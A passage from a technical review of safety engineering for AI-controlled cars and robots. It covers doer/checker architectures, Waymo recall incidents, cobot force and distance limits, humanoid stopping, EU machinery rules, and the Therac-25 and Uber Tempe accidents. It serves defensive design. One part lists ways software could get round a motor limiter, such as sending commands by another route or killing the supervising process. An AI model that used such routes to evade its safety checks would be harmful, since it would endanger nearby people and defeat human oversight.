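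Suppose each element fails dangerously 100 times per billion hours, and a tenth of these failures have a cause that also disables the other element. The shared failures alone come to 10 per billion hours, which uses up the whole ASIL D allowance. That fraction is slightly below the range Hauge and colleagues suggested for industrial equipment.

Independence includes freedom from interference, which means a fault in one element can't spread to the other. On a shared computer, this requires a memory protection unit to stop one program from overwriting another's data, and a watchdog to make sure each program runs on time. Messages between computers need protection against corruption. Without these measures, Schildbach explains, all the software on the computer must meet the highest ASIL of any program there.

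Sufficient independence also rules out common causes that these measures can't prevent, such as glare on a shared camera.

### Pairing a learned driver with a simpler checker

The driving software in an automated car usually includes neural networks, which fit poorly into ISO 26262. Engineers following the standard are expected to inspect source code and measure how much of it their tests have exercised. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safely Entering the Deep* that these methods reveal little about a network whose behaviour depends on hundreds of millions of numerical weights. After a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts, they recommended safety cages, in which other components keep a network's output within safe limits.

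The standard also accepts a component that was not developed under its process if experience shows that the component is safe enough. For ASIL D, Schildbach gives the limit as one incident per billion hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion hours without an incident. The robotaxi company Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Driving day and night, these vehicles would need 76 years to reach 3 billion hours, and strictly speaking nobody could change the software in that time.

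It is more practical to decompose the requirement into a QM part, assigned to the learned driving function, and an ASIL D part, assigned to a simpler checker. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe the resulting three-channel design in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

The doer is the learned function. It combines data from cameras, radar, lidar and maps, identifies objects, predicts how they will move, and proposes a path and speed. The checker tests the proposal and allows it or intervenes. A selector then passes the proposal to the steering and brakes, rejects it, or hands control to the fallback, a third channel that brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

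Level 2 of E-Gas could recompute the answer, but driving situations rarely have a single right answer. On an empty motorway, a car may safely stay in its lane, change lanes or slow down. The checker therefore tests whether a proposal breaks a limit, as a Simplex switch does. Because this split gives the doer no credit for safety, a safety requirement has no rated protection if its limit is missing or wrong.

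Shoker and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement in which a rule-based controller always stays in control and gives each AI module a deadline. If time is short, the module has to return a cruder result, such as "obstacle" instead of "elephant". If it still misses the deadline, the controller carries out a safe action on its own. This would help in cases like the 2018 Uber crash, in which the software decided to brake 4.7 seconds after first detecting a pedestrian. However, the proposal is a position paper without test results, and the controller would still need a way to detect obstacles.

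### The checker's view of the road

In Salako and Muhammad's example, the checker receives the car's speed and position, the proposed path, and object tracks, which record where nearby objects are and how they are moving. If the doer's perception software supplies the tracks, the checker can detect a path that passes too close to a tracked pedestrian, but it can't detect a pedestrian the doer has missed, whatever the ASIL of the checker's code.

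An independent checker therefore needs its own sensors and perception software, but it needs much less detail than the doer. In the delivery vehicle that Aniculaesei and colleagues tested, the checker tests whether lidar has measured anything solid in the vehicle's path. It does not have to tell a pedestrian from a post. Such a program is simple enough for engineers to inspect in the way that ISO 26262 expects. But lidar may register spray or exhaust fumes as solid objects, and a simple program has less information to rule them out.

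Designers then have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. According to Shoker and colleagues, a Tesla that hit a street sweeper in China in 2016 acted only if its camera and radar agreed. If each sensor misses 5 percent of obstacles independently, a car following this rule misses almost 10 percent. Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle would reduce this to 0.25 percent, but the car would also react to false alarms from both.

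Some researchers hope to build the redundancy into a single large network. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose separate encoders for camera and lidar data that feed a shared internal representation. If one sensor fails, the other should still supply enough information to drive. They compare the encoders to the independent elements of an ASIL decomposition.

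The comparison holds for a dead sensor but is weak for errors in the network. In the planned implementation, software projects the lidar points onto the camera image, and one vision network processes the combined data. A wrong calibration or a gap in that network's training would affect both sensors. The paper leaves verifying independence to future work, so for now the design may improve the doer but can't replace a separate checker.

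### Stopping in a fast lane

Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has been switched off. This is true of cruise control, because the driver takes over. A driverless car has to keep steering until it stops. From 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), braking at a gentle 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres, and the car would then be standing in a traffic lane. A driver coming from behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 135 metres to stop, which may be farther than the driver can see around a bend.

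Moving to the hard shoulder is safer but might take half a minute. During that time, the fallback has to detect other vehicles, steer and brake, even if the main computer or its power supply has failed. It therefore needs separate power, a second means of steering and braking, and enough sensors to change lanes.

Whether the fallback works when needed depends mostly on whether it was already broken. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it breaks during a 30-second manoeuvre is about 1 in 1.2 million. If the car tests it only once every ten hours of driving, a fault stays hidden for five hours on average. The chance that the fallback is already broken when the manoeuvre starts is then 1 in 2,000, which is 600 times higher. Testing it before every trip would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

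False alarms are also more serious in cars than in factories, where a needless stop mainly costs money. On a motorway, sudden braking can cause a collision. If a checker makes ten decisions a second and one in a million is a false alarm, it intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of Waymo's size, with each car driving ten hours a day, would have about 1,600 needless interventions daily. A checker could reduce the danger by starting with a mild response, such as leaving a larger gap to the car ahead, while it collects more data.

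A mild response, such as slowing down, can also be the wrong one. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a defect in Waymo's cars. On faster roads, they might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, and then lose control in the water. To choose correctly between stopping and driving on, a checker would need to estimate the depth of the water and the distance to the traffic behind.

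### Can a few rules cover traffic?

A checker needs a definition of dangerous driving that engineers can program. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

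For the first of these rules, RSS calculates the minimum distance to the car in front as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at a rate of up to c, while the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

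If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 5 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 58 metres. It falls to 25 metres if the designers assume that the front car brakes no harder than the rear one, so that c = 5. The formula is exact, but the result depends heavily on a judgement about how hard other drivers will brake. A high value of c leaves a gap that other cars will keep moving into, while a low value makes the gap too short when the car ahead brakes unusually hard.

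RSS suits a checker well because it is short, works with any doer, and needs only positions, speeds and the layout of the road. The opposing view is that traffic has too many situations for any compact set of rules to cover. Schildbach writes that the number of requirements for an automated car becomes enormous, and may even be infinite, because roads, weather, animals and other drivers can combine in so many ways. One remedy he mentions is restricting the car to well-defined environments.

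The two views conflict less than they seem to, because RSS covers only part of the problem. It defines when a car would be to blame for a collision, but many traffic duties apply even when no collision is near. Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after the company had deployed a software remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car can pass a bus at a safe distance from everything its sensors detect and still break a law meant to protect children who may run into the road.

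RSS is therefore a sensible lower layer, but it does not fully define safe driving. For example, a car driving down a closed lane, far from any other vehicle, satisfies the RSS distance rule.

### Which layer could have known that the road was closed?

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

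The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

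Each layer of the control stack had access to different information about the closures.

| Layer | What could show that the road is closed | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet software that plans routes | Closures announced by the road authority | Unannounced closures and changes of plan |
| Driving software | Signs, cones, work vehicles, police | Anything it fails to recognise or treats as less important |
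| Checker that uses the same perception | Cones that the driving software has recognised | Anything the driving software has missed |
| Checker with its own sensors | Solid objects in the car's path | The meaning of cones with a gap wide enough for a car |
| Brake and steering controllers | Nothing | Every closure |
| Remote staff | Camera images, or a call from the police | Anything that happens before someone alerts them |

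The pre-planned closures in Phoenix are the easiest case because the information existed before the cars set off. Fleet software could have blocked the ramps even if no car recognised a sign. Such a check depends on the road authority's data, which is independent of the car's cameras. The check doesn't help with a police traffic break, which may begin within minutes and moves along the road.

According to the report, the system in the Bay Area case involving cones failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. These causes call for different checks. If the system had recognised the cones but given them too little priority, a simple rule against crossing a line of cones could have stopped the car, even if the rule relied on the system's own perception. If it had not recognised them, only a checker with separate perception could have helped.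 That checker would also need to understand what a row of cones means, which would make it close to a learned model itself.

Waymo's remedy in June covered several layers. The company improved how the software recognises construction zones, gave these zones higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also improved the handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. The later incidents show that these changes were not enough, but not which part fell short. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.

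California's regulator cited the earlier corrective actions when it explained its decision, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Before the cars may return, Waymo has to provide sufficient evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban is itself a very dependable check because the software only has to identify a road as a freeway, which a map can record years in advance, and doesn't have to interpret traffic cones. The drawback was that all five areas with driverless freeway rides lost them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

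Waymo's first response to the flooding defect was similarly to restrict operation based on the weather and update its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). When driving software misjudges a whole class of situations, restricting where and when the car may drive is often the fastest independent check.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and what developers disclose

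The cars in the closed-lane incidents could have gone wrong without a malfunction. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, adapts and extends both standards for AI components in vehicles. Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance for building a convincing argument that an AI-based system is safe. A developer who uses a checker as part of that argument therefore needs evidence that the checker works and doesn't share the doer's weaknesses.

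Waymo's published filings contain little such evidence. The July recall report describes the causes and the remedy in some detail but does not mention an independent checker. The cars may well have one, since a recall report only has to cover the defect and the repair. If they do, the report does not show whether the checker approved the paths between the cones or had no rule about them.

A useful disclosure would have to separate missed dangers from false alarms. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a checker made 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. It was right 99.992 percent of the time, but if only 20 of the proposals were dangerous, it missed a tenth of them, which is a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. If the log recorded only "four errors", the checker could have missed anywhere from none to four of those 20 dangerous proposals,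 or up to 20 percent. The paper shows that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such coarse data can make a system look safer than it is.

Collecting the detailed data is difficult because an intervention changes what happens next. If the checker brakes and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, which requires assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

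## Practice in collaborative and humanoid robots

A robot arm is easier to check than a driverless car because it can stop almost anywhere without creating a new danger. So makers of collaborative robots, which are arms that work beside people without a fence, build in a safety controller that enforces a few physical limits. The same limits apply whether the command came from an engineer's program, an LLM or a software fault.

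### Limits that apply to every program

The safety controller typically has two channels. Each has its own processor and its own measurement of the joint angles, from which it calculates the arm's speed and position. The arm stops if either channel finds that a limit has been exceeded, or if their results differ by more than a small tolerance. The ordinary control program runs separately and can't change the limits, which an engineer enters at installation using a password.

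| Safety function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Monitored speed | Stops the arm if a joint or the gripper moves too fast |
| Monitored position | Stops the arm at virtual walls and joint limits |
| Monitored force | Stops the arm if a joint needs more torque than the movement should take |
| Monitored standstill | Leaves the motors on to hold the arm still, and cuts the power if anything moves |
| Safe torque off | Prevents the drives from producing torque |

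Safe torque off is the simplest of these. A motor turns only while its drive switches current through the windings in the right sequence. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so no command can produce torque, and brakes hold the arm up. Monitored standstill is more convenient when a worker steps in to load a part, because the arm can continue without a restart.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) describes three ways to stop a machine, with reference to the standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop slows the machine to a standstill under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also slows it to a standstill under control but leaves the power on.

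### Performance Level d and Category 3

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems on machinery, grades safety functions from Performance Level (PL) a to e. At PL d, the rate of dangerous failures is between 0.00001 and 0.0001 percent per hour, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. That is one dangerous failure per 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation, the same range as SIL 2 for functions that are used frequently.

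The standard also has categories for the structure of the control system, which are unrelated to the stop categories. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the system must detect the fault by the next demand on that function where that is reasonably practicable. Suppose one channel's speed reading freezes at 0.2 metres per second while the arm accelerates to 0.9. The other channel still stops the arm at its limit, and comparing the two readings reveals the fault. Several undetected faults together can still disable the safety function. Designers must also guard against a common cause disabling both channels. They score precautions such as separate wiring and different technologies, and must reach at least 65 points out of 100.

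Neither rating covers a wrong limit. If an engineer enters 1.5 metres per second where the safe limit is 0.5, both channels will enforce 1.5.

ISO 10218 applies these grades to industrial robots. Its 2011 edition set PL d and Category 3 as the default. The 2025 revision makes previously implied requirements explicit and adds new robot classes with matching requirements and test methods (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). The revision also includes cybersecurity requirements, which matter if an AI model shares a network with the computer engineers use to set the limits.

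The revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a space with people. The American standards body ANSI notes that the new text refers to a "collaborative application" instead of a "collaborative robot". This matters because the same arm can be safe with a foam pad in its gripper and dangerous with a drill.

### How far away a person must be

One way to protect people is to stop the arm before anyone can reach it. The required separation distance is

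S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the arm's speed towards the person, T_r is the time before braking starts, and T_s is the time the arm takes to brake. B is the braking distance. C allows for a hand that reaches ahead of the body part the sensor detects, and Z allows for measurement errors. Engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second unless they measure the person's speed.

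Suppose the arm in the factory cell moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, as in the earlier braking example. A laser scanner near the floor detects the worker's legs, and braking starts 0.1 seconds later.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The worker walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) | 0.48 m |
| The arm moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
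| The arm brakes | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 5) | 0.10 m |
| The worker's hand reaches ahead of the legs | Allowance | 0.85 m |
| Measurement errors | Allowance | 0.10 m |
| Total | | 1.63 m |

The bench is 1.5 metres from the arm, so the arm would have to slow from full speed to about 0.78 metres per second while the worker is there. If the stop depended on a 1.2-second model call instead of the scanner, the separation required at full speed would rise to about 4.5 metres.

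Over half of the 1.63 metres is the allowance for reaching, so a sensor that detects hands directly could save much more space than a faster controller. Halving the reaction time would save only 13 centimetres.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

If the arm has to work within reach of people, designers can instead limit the force of contact. ISO/TS 15066 set limits for each part of the body. The arm may press on the chest with at most 140 newtons, or strike it briefly with up to 280 newtons. Sustained pressure on the breastbone may not exceed 120 newtons per square centimetre.

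For an impact, engineers treat the body as a spring. The highest safe speed is

v = F ÷ √(μk)

where F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of that part of the body. The value μ combines the moving mass of the person, m_h, with that of the robot, m_r, so that 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the arm and a 2-kilogram bracket have an effective mass of 12 kilograms, the arm may move at up to 0.58 metres per second.

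Pressure depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. A force of 100 newtons through a pad of 20 square centimetres is a harmless 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through half a square centimetre of a bracket's edge is 200 newtons per square centimetre, well above the limit for the breastbone. The joints measure the same force in both cases, so the safety controller can't distinguish them.

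### When an AI changes the task

The safety controller can't detect a blade in the gripper or hot coffee in a cup. A blade can cut at forces far below any limit, and an abrupt stop may spill the coffee on someone. The arm can also do harm through a slow, gentle action that is wrong, such as opening a drain valve instead of the valve next to it.

Engineers normally deal with such hazards before the robot starts work. ANSI says the assessment of a collaborative process covers the tool and the workpiece as well as the robot. The limits are therefore valid only for the application the engineers assessed. In a conventional factory, someone has to change the program for a new workpiece, and that person can ask for a new assessment. An LLM can change the task as soon as someone types a sentence, and the safety controller does not detect the change.

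An ordinary change can invalidate the numbers. If the LLM has the arm carry a 10-kilogram part instead of the 2-kilogram bracket, the highest safe speed for an impact with the chest falls from 0.58 to 0.48 metres per second. If the arm picks up a rod that sticks out 60 centimetres towards the worker, the tip is that much closer to the worker than the gripper is.

The plant could prevent this by letting a gateway pass only tasks from the assessed list, each with a permitted tool and workpiece. Electronic coding on each tool would let the safety controller select the right limits without relying on the model's description. The arm could wait until the area is empty before doing anything not on the list. A model that recognises dangerous objects is useful as a further check but can't replace the assessment.

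### A language model that helps to write the limits

LLMs can also help engineers turn safety rules into checks. A prototype from April 2026 uses an LLM for this at design time and leaves it out of the running system. As Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, the LLM interprets ISO 13849 in the role of a safety expert and extracts quantities such as speed and delay. The system combines them into a predicate, a condition that is either true or false:

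d ≥ v·T + 1.5b

Whether the arm is far enough from a person depends on the distance between them, their highest relative speed, the time from capturing an image to making a decision, and the braking distance. Engineers are supposed to verify the result. While the robot runs, a neural network detects people in camera images and ordinary code tests the distance. The arm slows when someone comes near and makes a category 1 stop if they come too close.

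Two identical computers, each built around an inexpensive RK3588 chip, run this check in parallel. Each has its own memory and power supply and monitors the other's voltage and "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows it is still running. Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the delay averaged 35 milliseconds with one worker and 40 with several, with a maximum of 58. That is fast enough for the factory cell, but it doesn't include the time the stop signal takes to reach the brakes, and a longer test might find a longer delay.

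The predicate itself is more worrying because it gives a much shorter distance than the standard formula. For an arm moving at 1 metre per second and a person walking at 1.6, the predicate gives 0.30 metres with the longest measured delay, while the formula gives 0.57 metres even without its allowances for reaching and for measurement errors. The difference arises because the predicate's braking margin covers only a small part of the distance the person walks in the 0.2 seconds the arm takes to brake.

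Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tested the hardware by causing faults. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38 milliseconds. It took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so until the fault is detected, the second computer has to protect people with a sensor that still works.

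None of these faults was a failure by the neural network to detect a person. If both computers run the same network, they may well miss the same person, and the paper reports no rate for such misses. In separate tests on a workstation, models for detecting unusual objects had an average score (AUC) of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper presents the design as a path towards PL d and Category 3 and does not claim full certification. The design is promising as a cheap way to tolerate hardware faults, but there is little evidence of how well it protects people.

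### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes a standing humanoid fall. If a robot 1.75 metres tall toppled like a stiff rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second and could strike anyone within 1.75 metres. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which would change the speed and direction of the fall, but the fall would still be unsafe for someone standing beside it.

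Agility Robotics first relied on a remote emergency stop for Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories, then added a safety controller outside the robot. The controller was independent of Digit's own software, but the company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller, which made a lost connection a hazard.

Agility then put a safety PLC in the robot and added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to a controlled stop before the power goes off. The safety PLC provides functions at PL d, and a dedicated protocol protects safety messages on the robot's internal network, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Even so, every Digit deployed before the fifth generation worked behind physical barriers.

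The barriers were reasonable because a controlled stop depends on far more equipment than safe torque off does. The balance software, joint sensors, motors and battery must all keep working until the robot is stable. A fault in the balance software may both cause the danger and prevent the stop. A separate, simpler program that only makes the robot sit or kneel would help, as the simple controller does in a Simplex system. It would still need working motors and power, so designers can't make a humanoid's stop as independent as an arm's.

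Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, then stops or sits if necessary. Legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. Agility's partner FORT Robotics supplies a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot, and systems that give it information beyond what its own sensors collect. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) gives 2027 as the shipping date.

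The pendant is independent of the AI's judgement, but it helps only if the supervisor notices the danger in time. The AI is normally responsible for detecting people, so its miss rate is part of the safety case. Agility is contributing to TS 22440, the unfinished specification for AI in safety functions, and says AI safety performance must be quantifiable.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

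No published ISO standard fully covers humanoid robots. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply to industry. BSI lists these gaps in the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which will set safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies, Sárosi (2025) also found that standards lag behind the technology.

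According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work on the standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028. It was a working draft in January 2026 and had reached the committee-draft stage by June. After the committee agrees, the standard still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

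ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover homes or shops. The draft also leaves out hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids. A second part will cover integrating the robot into a particular application. A humanoid could therefore meet the first part and still be unsafe for a task that its LLM chooses.

### Redundancy or certified parts?

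Some developers want to replace expensive safety-rated components with several cheap ones. In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) proposes using an array of different low-cost sensors, with engineers validating the safety function as a whole. A "virtual cage" whose boundaries change as the robot and people move would replace the fixed cage. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, which sells robot safety software and would benefit from such a change.

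The argument is partly right. ISO 13849 ratings apply to the complete safety function, and a Category 3 system can use ordinary parts if engineers know the parts' failure rates and can show that the system detects faults. Two sensors of different types may also share fewer weaknesses than two identical certified sensors.

The objection to Sharif is that developers also need evidence that redundant sensors are reliable enough. Suppose each cheap sensor misses a person 5 percent of the time, and the robot stops if any of three sensors detects someone. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only one person in 8,000. To match a certified sensor that misses one in 1,000, the three could share no more than about 2 percent of their misses. The reviews of oil and gas equipment suggested 11 to 20 percent. A developer would need many trials to show that robot sensors do better, and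 those trials could use up much of the money saved by using cheap sensors.

The rest of the system needs testing as well. *Proposal*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, describes a hardware device that would cap the speed, acceleration and effort of each motor. A reply in the thread recommends sending commands by a second route, killing the supervising process, and checking that a limit that works at 10 commands a second also works at 200. These tests are cheaper than certification and would expose some of the most common ways around a check, but they can't replace the failure records and design reviews that support a rating.

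### How to end an action when permission is withdrawn

Someone may withdraw a robot's permission to act when there is no immediate danger, for example because a manager has cancelled the job. Gill-Lakhowal points out that a harmless action can still be unauthorised. But stopping midway can also create risks. If a care robot is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, an instant stop could leave the patient hanging or cause a fall.

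Eide and Holt therefore separate withdrawing authority from physically stopping the robot. In their proposed protocol, the robot first switches to a restricted fallback mode and slows down. It then brings the task to a safe intermediate state, such as returning the patient to a supported position, and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody takes over in time, the robot makes a category 1 or 2 stop. An immediate category 0 stop remains possible for emergencies such as a collision. Eide and Holt have not tested the protocol on a robot.

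Withdrawing permission also has to cancel commands already in transit. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a system that gives each permission a version number and attaches it to every movement command. If permission 7 ends and permission 8 replaces it, the robot ignores any command marked 7. An obstacle detector can revoke permission and stop the robot without waiting for the planning model.

The two ideas conflict if designers combine them carelessly, because a strict version check would also block the commands that return the patient to the bed. The exit therefore needs its own permission, covering only the approved movements. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of ways to authorise robot actions, lists this problem among its questions for any check: what should replace the model's command after a refusal? If the check refused the command because the model can't be trusted, a simpler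 program should supply the replacement.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points during a task and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit plan. Such tests would find gaps that a test at the start or end of a movement would miss. Eide and Holt leave open whether withdrawal is a safety function that needs a SIL or PL rating. It should have a rating if its failure could hurt someone. If a rated speed limit and stop protect people even if withdrawal fails, ordinary software may be enough to cancel a job.

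### What EU law will require from 2027

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. (The original text gave 14 January, and a correction changed the date.) Agility plans to expand in Europe early that year, so Digit 5 will be among the first humanoids subject to the new rules.

Under the regulation, manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions as part of their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to cause a dangerous situation. An AI model that could raise an arm's speed limit would be very hard to reconcile with these requirements.

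Machines with self-evolving behaviour are not allowed to act beyond their defined task and movement space. A safety controller can enforce the movement space with virtual walls, but it has no equivalent way to enforce the limits of the task. The manufacturer of a robot that accepts free-form instructions will need another layer to enforce those limits, such as a gateway with a list of assessed tasks.

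An independent body must also assess safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. People could dispute whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before sale. A network that detects people and triggers a stop would be an important test case.

The regulation can also affect companies that add an LLM to a robot they already own. A company takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if it makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan, the change creates a new hazard, and dealing with that hazard requires new guards and changes to the safety controls.

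## Accidents in which a check was removed, shared or missing

Engineers have sometimes removed a check because new software seemed to make it unnecessary or because it interfered with the new system. Most of the well-documented accidents that followed are older than large language models but, as with an AI model, the commands came from software that its developers could not fully verify.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

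The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from 1982. It treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter spread and weakened the X-rays that came out. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode, so the main hazard was firing the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

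*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. In the Therac-25, AECL moved most of these functions to software and left out some of the hardware. Eleven machines went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive radiation overdoses. Three of them died of the overdose or its complications.

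Two of the overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The operator selected X-rays by mistake, noticed, and changed the entry to electrons. One part of the software positioned the turntable, while another took about 8 seconds to set the beam and its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within those 8 seconds, the second part missed it, and the machine combined the turntable position for electrons with the beam settings for X-rays. In the first accident, the overloaded sensors gave such a low reading that the screen showed 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 requested, and the operator pressed the key to continue. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

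The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students used it, then not at all for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to how students edited their entries. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the bug was only a nuisance.

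AECL had reused software from its earlier machines when it built the Therac-25. Those machines had interlocks, so their good record was no evidence that the software was safe without them. Leveson and Turner warn that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs. An AI model that has worked well with functioning interlocks deserves the same caution if someone proposes to remove them.

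AECL's calculations made the problem harder to see. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. It improved the switch system and claimed the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000.

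A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a sensor to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. AECL did not install it at the time, and four more patients received overdoses after the consultant's report.

An interlock based on such a sensor could have prevented the last of these accidents, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The turntable was in a position that operators used only for aiming. The software should have checked for this, but it skipped the check whenever a counter was at zero, which happened on every 256th pass through a setup routine. The Tyler accidents were harder to detect because the turntable was in a permitted position. Only a check that also used information about the beam could have detected the dangerous combination.

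The final repair plan of July 1987 covered both cases. It added the position sensor, interlocks that tied the beam to the turntable, and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of the software. Previously, the software had shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a massive overdose. According to Leveson and Turner, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation.

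The plan also dealt with the operators' habit of restarting the machine. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators could continue with a single key press, up to five times in a row. After the repair, they had to re-enter all the settings whenever an interruption involved the dose. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in other machines. A software fault can disable such a backup, so it gives less protection than a true interlock.

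### Tempe: emergency braking switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's driving system controlled the car, a Volvo XC90, while an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

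The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which also includes Volvo's simulation of how its own systems would have responded.

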